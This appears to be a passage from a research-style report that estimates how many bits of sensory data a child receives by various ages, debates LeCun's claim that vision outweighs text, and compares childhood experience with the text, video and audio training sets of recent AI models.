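The estimate for hearing is the bit rate of CD audio. People can hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, and capturing them takes more than 40,000 samples a second. A CD uses 44,100 samples a second of 16 bits each in two channels, or 1.41 million bits a second. Since a CD recording contains nearly everything a listener could hear in the original sound, this is a reasonable upper limit for what the ears can send to the brain. It is about a twelfth of the 17.5 million bits a second in the two optic nerves, so vision carries more data than hearing wherever one measures.

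The comparison is less certain for touch. Four million receptors at 8 bits a second produce 32 million bits a second, more than the optic nerves carry. But that compares touch at the skin with vision after the retina has reduced it. It also assumes that every receptor sends 8 bits a second even when nothing is touching it. One commenter on the post points out that the nerves limit touch just as they limit vision, and another looked for an estimate for those nerves but didn't find a good one. So vision dominates touch at the receptors and probably in the nerves too. Even if all 32 million bits a second reached the brain, sight, hearing and touch together would come to about 2 petabytes by age 18, far less than the 40 petabytes at the visual receptors.

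### Correcting the forum estimate

The commenters' main objection to *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* is that most of this data never reaches the brain. One commenter estimates that the optic nerves carry 1 to 10 million bits a second. A reply uses the top of that range, deducts 30% for sleep, leaves out the other senses and arrives at about 0.78 petabytes by age 30. Those inputs should give 0.83 petabytes, or 0.71 with the waking hours used here. With the same waking hours, the bottom of the range would give about 0.07 petabytes.

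The reply's total is about 200 times smaller than the original. Counting at the optic nerve instead of the receptors reduces the total by a factor of 130, excluding sleep reduces it by a factor of about 1.5, and leaving out the other senses reduces it by only 3%.

The post's writer wasn't convinced that discarded data should be left out of the count. The writer argued that a neural network also gets nothing from a pattern it has already learned, because its predictions need no correction, yet that pattern still counts as training data. The commenter answered that a network has to process a familiar example before it turns out to be useless. The equivalent in a person is looking at the same bedroom wall again, which sends a signal to the brain but teaches it almost nothing. Detail that the retina removes never reaches the brain.

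The commenter's distinction is right for estimating what a child's brain has to learn from, so the count should start at the optic nerve. A count at the receptors is more relevant to building a machine that learns from raw camera images, because the machine must also do the retina's processing. Even then, 40 petabytes is the wrong target, because it is calculated as if the cones worked at capacity throughout childhood.

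The next table applies each rate for vision to the same waking hours.

| Estimate | Quantity used | Bits a second | By age 4 | By age 18 | By age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, receptors | Supposed firing rate, at one bit each time | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 9.4 petabytes | 51 petabytes | 92 petabytes |
| Zheng and Meister, receptors, rounded | Capacity | 10⁹ | 7.2 petabytes | 40 petabytes | 71 petabytes |
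| LeCun in 2024, both optic nerves | Not stated, close to capacity | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 petabytes | 6.3 petabytes | 11 petabytes |
| Zheng and Meister, one optic nerve | Capacity | 10⁸ | 720 terabytes | 4 petabytes | 7.1 petabytes |
| LeCun in 2025, both optic nerves | Not stated, close to information carried | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 115 terabytes | 630 terabytes | 1.1 petabytes |
| Koch and colleagues, one human optic nerve, rounded | Information carried | 10⁷ | 72 terabytes | 400 terabytes | 710 terabytes |

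LeCun's later total is higher than the one in the last row mainly because he counts both eyes. A second optic nerve doubles the bits that reach the brain but much less than doubles what a child can learn, because both eyes usually look at the same thing.

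## Working out what is left after compression

Every total so far counts each moment's data in full, but most of what a person sees could be predicted from what they saw an instant earlier. When a child looks at a kitchen table, it is in the same place and the same colour a thirtieth of a second later. If she turns her head, the whole scene shifts together, so the new view could be predicted from the old one and the direction and speed of the turn, except for whatever has appeared at the edge.

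According to IEEE Spectrum, video frames resemble each other so closely that researchers at Meta could hide up to 95% of each frame when they trained a model to fill in the hidden parts.

There are three ways to reduce a signal by removing its redundancy, the part that is predictable, and each removes more than the last. Exact compression shortens the description but lets someone rebuild the original bit for bit. Lossy compression also discards detail that a viewer is unlikely to notice. The third way keeps only what helps to predict what will happen next or to decide what to do.

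On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the example of a car driving down a tree-lined road on a windy day, when the leaves move in ways nobody can predict. An exact recording has to include every movement of every leaf. A lossy recording can blur the leaves but must keep them moving, or viewers would notice. To drive the car, it is enough to know that there are trees and that their leaves are moving.

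### Storing a childhood as video and sound

*An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants*, a study of what babies see in their first weeks, used head cameras that recorded a field of view 69 degrees across at 1,280 by 720 pixels, 30 times a second. At the usual 24 bits per pixel for colour, such a camera produces 664 million bits a second before compression. Over the 88,000 waking hours of a childhood, that comes to 26 petabytes.

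Exact compression typically shrinks camera footage by a factor of only two or three, which would leave about 10 petabytes. It doesn't shrink the footage more because a camera's sensor adds faint random noise to every frame, and an exact copy has to preserve that noise.

Ordinary video files are far smaller, at about 1 to 5 million bits a second. The software stores a complete frame now and then. For the frames in between, it records how blocks of the picture have moved and what else has changed, and it rounds off fine detail. At these rates an 18-year childhood would take up 40 to 200 terabytes, and the first four years 7 to 36.

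The software compares only frames that are close together in time, so it stores the same kitchen again every morning, which inflates these totals. Much of the stored detail is also detail a person would not see well, since, as Zheng and Meister point out, people see fine detail and colour well only within a few degrees of where they are looking. At the centre of gaze, however, the camera records only about 19 pixels per degree, while a person with normal sight can resolve about 60.

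Compressed sound adds little. Eighteen years of sound would take up 56 terabytes as uncompressed CD audio. EnCodec, a neural network that Meta released in 2022, has learned from recordings how to compress and restore sound. It uses 1,500 to 24,000 bits a second, which would reduce the total to between 59 and 950 gigabytes. A transcript of the 139 million words a child might hear in that time would take up only about 700 megabytes, but it would lose the voices, the tone and every sound that isn't speech.

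Researchers have also built learned codecs for video. A codec that halved the bit rate of ordinary video would still leave 20 to 100 terabytes, so better codecs alone won't shrink the video of a childhood to the size of a transcript.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister get a far smaller number by measuring what people do with the signal. They look at how many different correct actions a person could have taken in a given time and ignore variations that don't matter to the task.

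Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to be worth five or six bits. But English is so predictable that, by Claude Shannon's estimate, each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore

**2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second**

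The fingers may be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also use contests in which people take in information first and act on it later.

| Task | What the person has to get right | Time taking it in | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | One of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions (65 bits) | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of 52! possible orders (226 bits) | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
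| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

These are performances by champions, and they are at most twice as fast as typing. Some of the everyday tasks that Zheng and Meister list are faster, with reading English at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. Ten bits a second is therefore a round number for results between about 5 and 50. At that rate, a childhood comes to 400 megabytes, and the full range gives 200 megabytes to 2 gigabytes.

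Zheng and Meister argue that the common impression of seeing far more than this at a glance is an illusion. They suggest testing it by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the room. They also consider an artist known for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have needed 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits a second over a 45-minute flight.

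The 400 megabytes is not the amount of data a person learns from. The typist's rate is low partly because the typist already knows English. To someone with no knowledge of English, a character that could be any of 26 letters or a space would carry almost 4.8 bits. Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The ten-bit rate does not count the years of reading that made English predictable to them.

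Unconscious learning is a harder problem for the low figure, because the brain might absorb patterns that never affect what a person can report. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so the lines they saw covered perhaps 40 of the 180 degrees of possible orientation. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. Learning other general properties of scenes, such as the typical mix of colours, also adds few bits, because these properties are much the same across the field of view, so the brain needs to learn them only once.

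The calculation is sound for such general properties, but a child also learns particular things, such as what her grandmother looks like from behind. The calculation also gives only the amount of information learned, and the kittens received far more than 2 bits of visual signal while learning it.

### Memory and language

Landauer's estimate of a billion bits in memory has the same limitation, although he reached it differently. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he worked from the rates at which people put information into long-term memory and lose it. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how he treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out.

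Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took tests minutes to days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help. Often a second group took the test without having seen the material. If the first group got 80% right and the second got 60%, only the difference would count as memory. Dividing the amount remembered by the time spent studying gave about 2 bits a second for every kind of material.

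At that rate, ignoring forgetting, a person stores about 80 megabytes by 18 and passes a billion bits in their late twenties. Merkle considers the lifetime figure accurate only to within an order of magnitude. He also notes that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer titled a 1988 paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

Mollica and Piantadosi limited their estimate of 1.5 megabytes to knowledge of a language. Most of it comes from a simple multiplication:

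**40,000 words × 300 dimensions of meaning × 1 bit = 12 million bits**

The dimensions are like the axes of a map on which words with similar meanings lie close together, and one bit per axis records roughly which side a word is on. The forms of the words add 400,000 bits, at 10 bits per word. Mollica and Piantadosi tested how well people know word frequencies by asking 251 people to pick the more common of two words. Participants were right 76.6% of the time, as if they sorted words into about four levels of frequency. That takes 2 bits per word, or 80,000 bits in all. Grammar adds only about 700 bits.

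By design, the result does not depend on how anyone learns. A child who learned with perfect efficiency from perfectly informative lessons might need only 1.5 megabytes of them. Real children hear "dog" while several things are in view, and need many occasions to work out what the word refers to.

| What is measured | Rate | By age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video from a head camera | 664 million bits a second | 26 petabytes |
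| Ordinary compressed video | 1 to 5 million bits a second | 40 to 200 terabytes |
| Information expressed in behaviour | 10 bits a second | 400 megabytes |
| Information kept in long-term memory | 2 bits a second | 80 megabytes |
| Knowledge of a language | 1,900 bits a day | 1.5 megabytes |

The last three rows describe the outputs of learning or perception, and an output can be far smaller than the evidence needed to produce it. A jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty is at most one bit, but the jury may need two weeks of testimony to reach it.

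### The dispute over redundancy

We can't tell from the output how much data a learner needs, so we have to ask how much the input is worth. Some people hold that learners gain very little from redundant data, so raw totals are misleading. This view draws on information theory. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) recounts that Shannon's followers designed codes to remove redundancy, because repeated symbols take up space without adding information.

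In *A life is worth 10^x tokens*, Placidi (2026) relays a thought experiment from the AI researcher François Chollet. If the human eye had twice the resolution, it would deliver more raw bits, but people would gain hardly any useful concepts.

Experimental evidence supports this position. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* describes splitting images into components, from those that vary most between images to those that vary least. Models could recognise objects and estimate depth remarkably well from any of these components, even the least variable. For these tasks, then, an image contains the necessary information several times over, and its byte count includes the repetition.

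When Lex Fridman suggested that text might contain more information than its size implies because language is more compressed than video, LeCun agreed, but he said that the compression makes text worse for self-supervised learning. A model that learns by predicting hidden data can improve only if the visible data contains clues to what is hidden. A perfectly compressed file has no such clues, so a model trained to predict its next bit would learn nothing.

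Text contains a lot of redundancy. Computers usually store an English letter in eight bits. If Shannon was right that a letter carries about one bit of information, lossless compression could shrink text about eightfold, which is more than it typically shrinks camera footage. Video is far more redundant than text only after noise and other unpredictable detail have been removed.

This detail has also caused LeCun trouble in practice. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that self-supervised learning proved much harder with video than with text. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before text prediction succeeded. If redundancy were all that mattered, video should have been easier.

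LeCun's explanation is that a program can give a probability to every possible next word, because the number of words is limited, but no one knows how to do the same for every possible next video frame. When a camera pans across a room, a model might reasonably predict a wall and a lamp, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details.

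LeCun favours a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which predicts abstract descriptions of video rather than pixels. An encoder produces these descriptions, and another part predicts the description of a hidden section from that of the visible part. Training rewards the encoder for keeping as much predictable information as it can and dropping the rest. In 2024, LeCun told Fridman that a video version could identify actions well and showed early signs of telling possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

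LeCun has also worked on removing redundancy. He co-wrote *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021), which describes a method of training a network on images. The method is named after the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the senses recode highly redundant input into statistically independent parts. The network learns to produce matching descriptions of two distorted copies of an image while avoiding repetition among the parts of each description. The redundancy in the images makes this learning possible, and little of it remains in the finished description.

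### What the past says about the future

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, and Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2008), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, offer a way to separate them. They define predictive information as the amount that past data reveals about future data. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of signal lasting a time T, then the predictive information between that stretch and the next one, lasting T′, is

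**I = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)**

I is zero if the two stretches are unrelated, because describing them together takes as many bits as describing them separately. If the second repeats the first, describing it takes no extra bits, so I equals the number of bits needed to describe the second stretch on its own.

For a signal whose statistics stay the same over time, entropy has a part that grows in proportion to time and a remainder:

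**S(T) = S₀T + S₁(T)**

S₀ is the steady rate at which the signal produces unpredictable information. Substituting S₀T into the first formula gives S₀T + S₀T′ − S₀(T + T′), which is zero, so the steady part contributes nothing to prediction and only S₁ is left. Because S(T) ÷ T approaches S₀ as T grows, S₁(T) ÷ T must approach zero. Predictive information therefore always grows more slowly than the signal, and over a long life, most of what arrives is useless for prediction.

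A million coin tosses make a good test of both sides. The table shows three cases. In the third, someone draws the coin from a bag in which every bias, from always tails to always heads, is equally common.

| A million symbols from | Smallest exact description (bits, on average) | Information about future symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A coin known to be fair | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| One fair toss, copied a million times | 1 | 1 |
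| A coin of unknown bias | 721,000 | 9.4 |

Redundancy is necessary for learning to predict, but more redundancy doesn't mean there is more to learn. The fair coin has no redundancy, and watching it doesn't help predict the next toss, which supports LeCun. The copied toss supports his critics, because it is almost entirely redundant and everything there is to learn is in the first symbol.

With the unknown coin, exact compression removes about 279,000 bits of redundancy. The million tosses contain only 9.4 bits that help predict future ones, and these bits amount to a good estimate of the coin's bias. The figure was already 2.7 bits after 100 tosses and 6.0 after 10,000, so someone who threw away 99% of the million tosses would keep almost two-thirds of the predictive information.

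That result depends on there being only one thing to learn. Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information can behave in three ways as the data gets longer, using simulated chains of a billion symbols, each either up or down. In the first chain, a single fixed rule linked neighbouring symbols, so only the latest symbol helped to predict the next and predictive information stayed constant. In the second, the strength of the link changed every 400,000 symbols. A longer stretch of data gave a better estimate of the current strength, and predictive information grew logarithmically, as it does with the coin. In the third, symbols also affected others far away in the chain, with many different strengths. Longer stretches revealed weaker and more distant connections, and predictive information grew as a power of the length.

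How much a child gains from more years of experience depends heavily on whether predictive information grows logarithmically or as a power law. Suppose, for illustration, that it grows as the square root of experience. Discarding 99% of the data would then lose 90% of the predictive information. An 18-year-old, who has been awake 5.5 times as long as a four-year-old, would have 2.3 times as much predictive information. If the growth were logarithmic, those 14 extra years would add only about 1.2 bits for each quantity to be learned.

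Everyday experience seems more like the third chain, because there are always more people, objects and words to learn about. Bialek and colleagues say there are hints that language belongs to this class. If vision does too, most of a child's raw data is still useless for prediction, but the child keeps learning from more experience. In that case, LeCun's critics would be right to reject the byte total as a measure of knowledge, but that wouldn't mean a small sample would be enough.

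The theory also has limits as a guide to training. It assumes that the statistics of the signal don't change, but a baby's view changes a great deal when she learns to crawl. It also describes what an ideal learner could extract from the data, and a real learner may need many more examples to extract the same predictive information. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* adds that learning a source with more predictive information takes more data and a learner with more adjustable parameters.

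### What infants see again and again

Cameras worn by infants show that much of what they see is the same few things. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, the three people an infant sees most account for about 80% of the faces in view during the first year. Similarly, across 147 mealtimes with babies aged eight to ten months, a very few kinds of object were constantly in view and most kinds were rare.

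Even the shapes that babies see are repetitive at three to 13 weeks old. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* compared head-camera recordings from ten babies and ten adults, and found that the babies' views mostly contained few edges, which ran in few directions.

Neither the number of distinct faces a baby sees, which is tiny, nor the number of frames, which runs to millions, is quite the right measure of her data. Her mother's face seen from the side in lamplight is a different image from the same face seen from below at breakfast. The baby has to learn to recognise both as the same person, and she can't learn that from a single picture.

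Repetition may also make later learning faster. *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* looked at when babies heard the names of 40 kinds of mealtime object. The names were rare, but on average an object appeared at 74% of the mealtimes when someone said its name. At those meals, the object was in the baby's view for about three minutes. The proposed explanation is that a baby who has seen a cup at many earlier meals already remembers it well, so hearing "cup" once or twice may be enough to connect the word to the object.

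Ordinary video at 30 frames a second would store those three minutes as 5,400 pictures of a cup, most of them nearly identical, and compression would shrink them to very little. But on this account the earlier meals, while adding few new bits, made one spoken word much more informative. The recordings can't prove that babies learn this way, since nobody varied how often the babies saw the cups. Still, they suggest it is risky to discard repeated experience just because it looks redundant.

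### Counting concepts

A few people have tried to avoid the problem by counting ideas instead of bits. Placidi estimates that a person encounters one useful concept a second on average, starting at perhaps ten a second in childhood and falling to one every hundred seconds by age 20 as life becomes less surprising. He assumes 18 waking hours a day for 20 years, which gives about 470 million concepts. The waking hours used in this report would give about 360 million.

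Sleep is the smallest source of error. Placidi's rates for children and 20-year-olds differ by a factor of a thousand, and the average of one concept a second is a guess between the two. He also doesn't define a concept precisely enough for two people to count the same number in a minute of ordinary life.

His comparison with language models also contains an arithmetic error. He assumes that a sentence of about ten tokens provides one concept and that current models train on about 10 trillion tokens. That gives 1 trillion concepts, not the 10 billion he calculated. With the corrected figure, the models have encountered about 2,000 times as many concepts as his 20-year-old, so his conclusion that the two are of the same order of magnitude no longer holds.

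One concept a second is more plausible as a rate of thought than as a rate of learning. A person who picked one word from 40,000 every second would process about 15 bits a second, close to Zheng and Meister's rate. But a child who learned one new concept a second would know all 40,000 word meanings in Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate after 11 hours awake, which is far too fast. Nearly all of Placidi's 470 million concepts must therefore be repeat encounters with familiar ones, so counting concepts instead of bytes leaves the value of repetition just as uncertain.

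## Comparing a childhood with the training sets of AI models

A child can take in far fewer words than a model but more bytes, so the fairest comparisons use the same unit for the child and the model, whether words of text, hours of video or hours of sound.

Most of the figures come from open models, because the developers of the leading closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the contents or proportions of their training sets. Frank noted in 2023 that many companies kept even the size secret. Open models are close enough to closed ones in ability to be a useful guide. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its open model V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning.

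### Text, video and sound

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion for another open model, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3 and 6.1 trillion for Olmo 7B. At 0.8 words a token, these sets contain between 5 and 26 trillion words. That is 24,000 to 260,000 times as many words, or roughly 10⁵ times as many, as a person who has taken in 100 to 200 million by age 18.

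Tokens vary in size between models, but not enough to matter here. Motif 3 can treat several words as one token, and its developers estimate that other models' tokenizers would split the same training text into more than 15 trillion tokens.

Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* says that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. If a child hears 7.7 million words a year, that implies about 700 billion words of training text. At the same pace, a child would need 3.4 million years to hear all of V4-Pro's training text.

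The gap is much smaller for video, where a million hours is about 11 childhoods. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video version of LeCun's JEPA design trained on more than a million hours. The chip maker NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Predict2.5, a world model (a program that predicts how a scene will change), on about 200 million clips. According to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), the clips last 5 to 60 seconds, so together they run for between 280,000 and 3.3 million hours, or 3 to 38 childhoods. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 347.7 million clips for a later model, which come to between 5 and 66 childhoods if they are of similar length.

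Far more video is available than most of these models use. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) describe an open collection of 13.5 million hours of video, or 153 childhoods. They trained their own video models on clips totalling at most 168,000 hours, or less than two childhoods.

Video that resembles a child's own experience is scarcer. *SWAM* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose training data includes about 37,000 hours of general video, egocentric video and demonstrations with hand-held grippers. About 11,000 of those hours are egocentric video, which is less time than a four-year-old has been awake.

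The number of hours of video in a collection can also be very different from the number a model processes in training. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) calculates that one version of V-JEPA 2 processed about 405 million training samples. A quarter of these were still images. If the rest were two-second clips, the length the paper assumes for its own model, this V-JEPA 2 version processed about 169,000 hours of video, or just under two childhoods. Its training also sampled 614 hours of short action clips as often as a YouTube collection listed at 1.6 million hours.

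When Assran and colleagues increased their training set from 2 million videos to 22 million, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by only one percentage point. In a separate comparison, choosing YouTube scenes that resembled carefully selected datasets raised average accuracy by 1.4 points.

Speech models train on even more hours. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives 13 million hours of audio for its model, and *ConvexLLM* (2026) lists more than 100 million for Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio. Alibaba's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) also gives more than 100 million hours, but of "audio-visual" data. If Dupoux's range is extended to age 18, a child hears only 3,000 to 18,000 hours of speech by then.

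| Kind of data | One childhood | Recent training sets | Training set ÷ childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 to 200 million words | 5 to 26 trillion words | 24,000 to 260,000 |
| Video | 88,000 waking hours | 1 million hours (V-JEPA 2) to 100 million (Qwen3.5-Omni, including sound) | 11 to 1,100 |
| Audio, against all waking hours | 88,000 hours | 13 to 100 million hours | 150 to 1,100 |
| Audio, against speech only | 3,000 to 18,000 hours | 13 to 100 million hours | 700 to 32,000 |

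A low count of training hours may not include a lot of earlier training. ConvexLLM's developers used at most 271,000 hours of audio, and their model beat Kimi-Audio, which was trained on about 13 million hours, on a combined score from eleven spoken tests. But they started with a speech encoder that OpenAI had trained on 5 million hours and a language model that had been trained on text.

### How the ranking reverses

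The next table compares V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens of text with one childhood. The second row converts the child's experience into tokens as a multimodal model might. Qwen3.5-Omni can fit 400 seconds of video, sampled at one frame a second, into 256,000 tokens, so it uses at most 640 tokens per second of video.

| What is counted | Child by 18 | V4-Pro's text | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
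| Words | 139 million | 26 trillion | The model's, by 190,000 times |
| Tokens, at 640 per second of experience | 200 billion | 33 trillion | The model's, by 160 times |
| Bytes after compression | 40 to 200 terabytes | 17 terabytes | The child's, by 2 to 12 times |
| Bytes in both optic nerves, against plain text | 630 terabytes | 132 terabytes | The child's, by 5 times |
| Bytes at the light receptors, against plain text | 40 petabytes | 132 terabytes | The child's, by 300 times |

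Every row compares the same child with the same model, but the ratio between them varies by a factor of more than 50 million. The compressed figure for text uses Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, and the compressed figure for the child assumes ordinary video files.

LeCun's claim that a four-year-old has seen as many bytes as all the text on the internet depends on a low figure for the internet. His figure of 10¹⁴ bytes is slightly less than the training text of V4-Pro alone. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, which is about 2 petabytes. At LeCun's later rate of 2 megabytes a second, a person would take in that much through the eyes by about age 51.

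A model trained on enough video also takes in more bytes than a child. A million hours of ordinary compressed video takes up 450 terabytes to 2.25 petabytes, 11 times as much as a childhood stored the same way. LeCun's comparison therefore applies to models that learn from text, but no longer to every large model.

These ratios do not measure sample efficiency, because they leave out what each learner can do afterwards. Spark-Audio 1.0, for example, recognises speech in 99 languages, which no 18-year-old can do. If its 13 million hours of training data were divided equally, each language would have about 131,000 hours, or one and a half childhoods of waking time. The real division is surely unequal, and a child learns to do much more with a language than recognise it. Still, the model may be less wasteful than the total of 150 childhoods suggests.

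Neither the number of words nor the number of bytes is a good measure of how useful data is. A word count leaves out what a child sees, such as the dog in front of them when someone says "dog". Counting bytes includes the dog, but also the texture of the carpet behind it, and weights each only by how much storage it takes.

### LeCun's argument against text alone

LeCun concludes that language models can't reach human-level intelligence by training on more text. The byte comparison is the best-known part of his argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

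People rarely write down what everyone already knows about the physical world, such as how a full cup behaves when carried. Children learn how things fall and move by watching, without anyone labelling what they see. The Next Web reports LeCun as saying that machines still can't match even a house cat. A cat can't read, so it must have learned to get around a kitchen from something other than text. LeCun estimates that a person would need about 400,000 years to read 10¹⁴ bytes of text. If models have been trained on that much and still can't do a cat's everyday tasks, training them on the same amount of similar text again seems unlikely to help.

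If text lacks something important, LeCun's byte counts show that vision could supply a great deal of additional data, but not that intelligence requires it.

Whether he is right depends partly on what "human-level" includes. Language models have become much better at desk work. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Pro outperformed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at multi-step tasks such as writing software, and approached the stronger Opus 4.5. If a lack of physical experience were a serious obstacle to all reasoning, it would probably have stopped text-heavy models well before this point.

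After pretraining V4-Pro on text, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and receives rewards for good answers. It then combined their skills in one model. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a way of making new data, because the model generates many attempts and learns from those that pass a check. When a model writes code and the code is tested, for example, the result is information that wasn't in the pretraining text.

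Many current models also learn from images, video and sound. Qwen3.5-Omni can write code from spoken and visual instructions, an ability its developers say they did not plan. Such models are evidence against the view that language models have stopped improving, but they can't show how far text alone would go. LeCun objects that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text still leaves out most of what matters about the physical world.

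The evidence from physical tasks is more favourable to him. After training V-JEPA 2 on internet video, Assran and colleagues needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it to control a robot arm. Given pictures of the desired result, it then picked up and placed objects in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. Training on so much video first seems to have reduced the amount of robot data needed, although moving an object on a table is much easier than tidying a house.

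NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 also learns from video. Its developers report that, when they wrote their paper, an adapted version ranked first on RoboArena, which compares robot-control models. Cosmos 3 generates complete video, while JEPA predicts only abstract descriptions of it. Cosmos 3's success therefore supports LeCun's view that robots need something like video more than it supports his view of how they should learn from it.

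### Blindness and deafblindness

People born blind are a more direct test of whether intelligence requires a large visual intake. They receive none of the 630 terabytes that the optic nerves would carry by age 18 at LeCun's later rate. Sound at CD quality, a generous upper limit for hearing, would provide 56 terabytes over the same period. By this count, a person born blind receives about 8% of the usual data from sight and hearing, yet blind people become lawyers, programmers and mathematicians.

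Patel argues from such cases that the billions of tokens' worth of sensory data in a childhood can't be what makes people intelligent. He cites no study of blind or deaf people's intelligence, though one clear case would be enough to refute the claim that intelligence requires vision.

Deafblindness removes even more of the data. At the rates in the forum post discussed earlier, touch, taste and smell make up about 2.4% of the data collected at the receptors. Their share of what reaches the brain could be much larger, because the retina discards much of the visual signal.

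Helen Keller, the usual example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after about 6,300 waking hours. At LeCun's later rate, she had by then received about 46 terabytes through her eyes, 40% of his total for a four-year-old. Her education shows that a person can learn language and much else without further sight or hearing, but what she saw and heard in those first months may have helped. People who are deafblind from birth would be a better test, but several of the conditions that cause deafblindness also affect the brain, so average test results would be hard to interpret.

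Patel similarly argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still become fully intelligent. He gives no count, and the argument is less convincing for a deaf child in a signing family. That child sees people sign all day, including to each other, and may receive about as much language as a hearing child.

LeCun could accept all of this and still say that a text-only model lacks something essential. A blind child drops a spoon, hears it hit the floor and reaches down to find it. Many such experiences can teach her that objects fall and still exist when she isn't touching them. She also moves around, discovers what her actions do and gets responses from other people, whereas a text-only model has only been trained on descriptions of such experiences.

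That reply is consistent with the idea that a learner needs some contact with the world, but it undermines the argument based on the number of bytes. If touch and movement can replace vision, a much smaller stream of data must be enough. The child's ability to act and observe the result may matter more, and the byte count doesn't measure that.

Blind people also learn many visual facts from language. Someone who has never seen a window can know that people see through glass but not through a brick wall, and can use that knowledge correctly. This is evidence that text can teach some of what sight does, though the blind person already knows what windows and walls are from touching them. Nobody learns language without any other kind of experience, so we can't learn from blind people whether a learner could start with words alone.

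### Why children need fewer words

Frank and Patel draw the opposite lesson from the same comparison. They are struck by how little language a child needs. Frank estimates that by the age of 20, a person may have taken in 400 million words if they grew up surrounded by speech and read two or three books a week, but only 30 million if they heard little speech and didn't read. In 2023, he put the gap between people and models at three to five orders of magnitude, based on training sets of up to 3.6 trillion tokens. V4-Pro's training set is nine times larger than the largest of those.

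Patel puts the gap at close to a million times. At his figure of 200 million tokens for a person, that ratio implies a training set of almost 200 trillion tokens, near the top of the range he gives for the leading models. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 165,000 times the person's total, roughly a sixth of Patel's ratio.

Counting the other senses narrows the gap. Patel estimates that a childhood of sensory experience is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and the 200 billion calculated above from Qwen3.5-Omni's limits falls within that range. The model would still have hundreds or thousands of times as much data as the child.

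Patel also compares people and machines at particular skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 previous years count as preparation, he says, the self-driving car companies Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data.

One objection is that the brain is simply bigger. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and guesses that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models do learn more from the same data, but a formula from the 2022 Chinchilla study of language models suggests a limit:

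**loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ**

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. The study's values for a and b were 0.34 and 0.28. When model size and data are best balanced for a given computing budget, the size term (A/N^a) is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82 times the data term (B/D^b). Making the model infinitely large removes the size term, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the loss. The model then needs 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times, less data.

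Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The formula suggests that enlarging these models won't close a 100,000-fold gap. But it describes one family of programs learning to predict text, so we can't use it to estimate how much data a different design would need.

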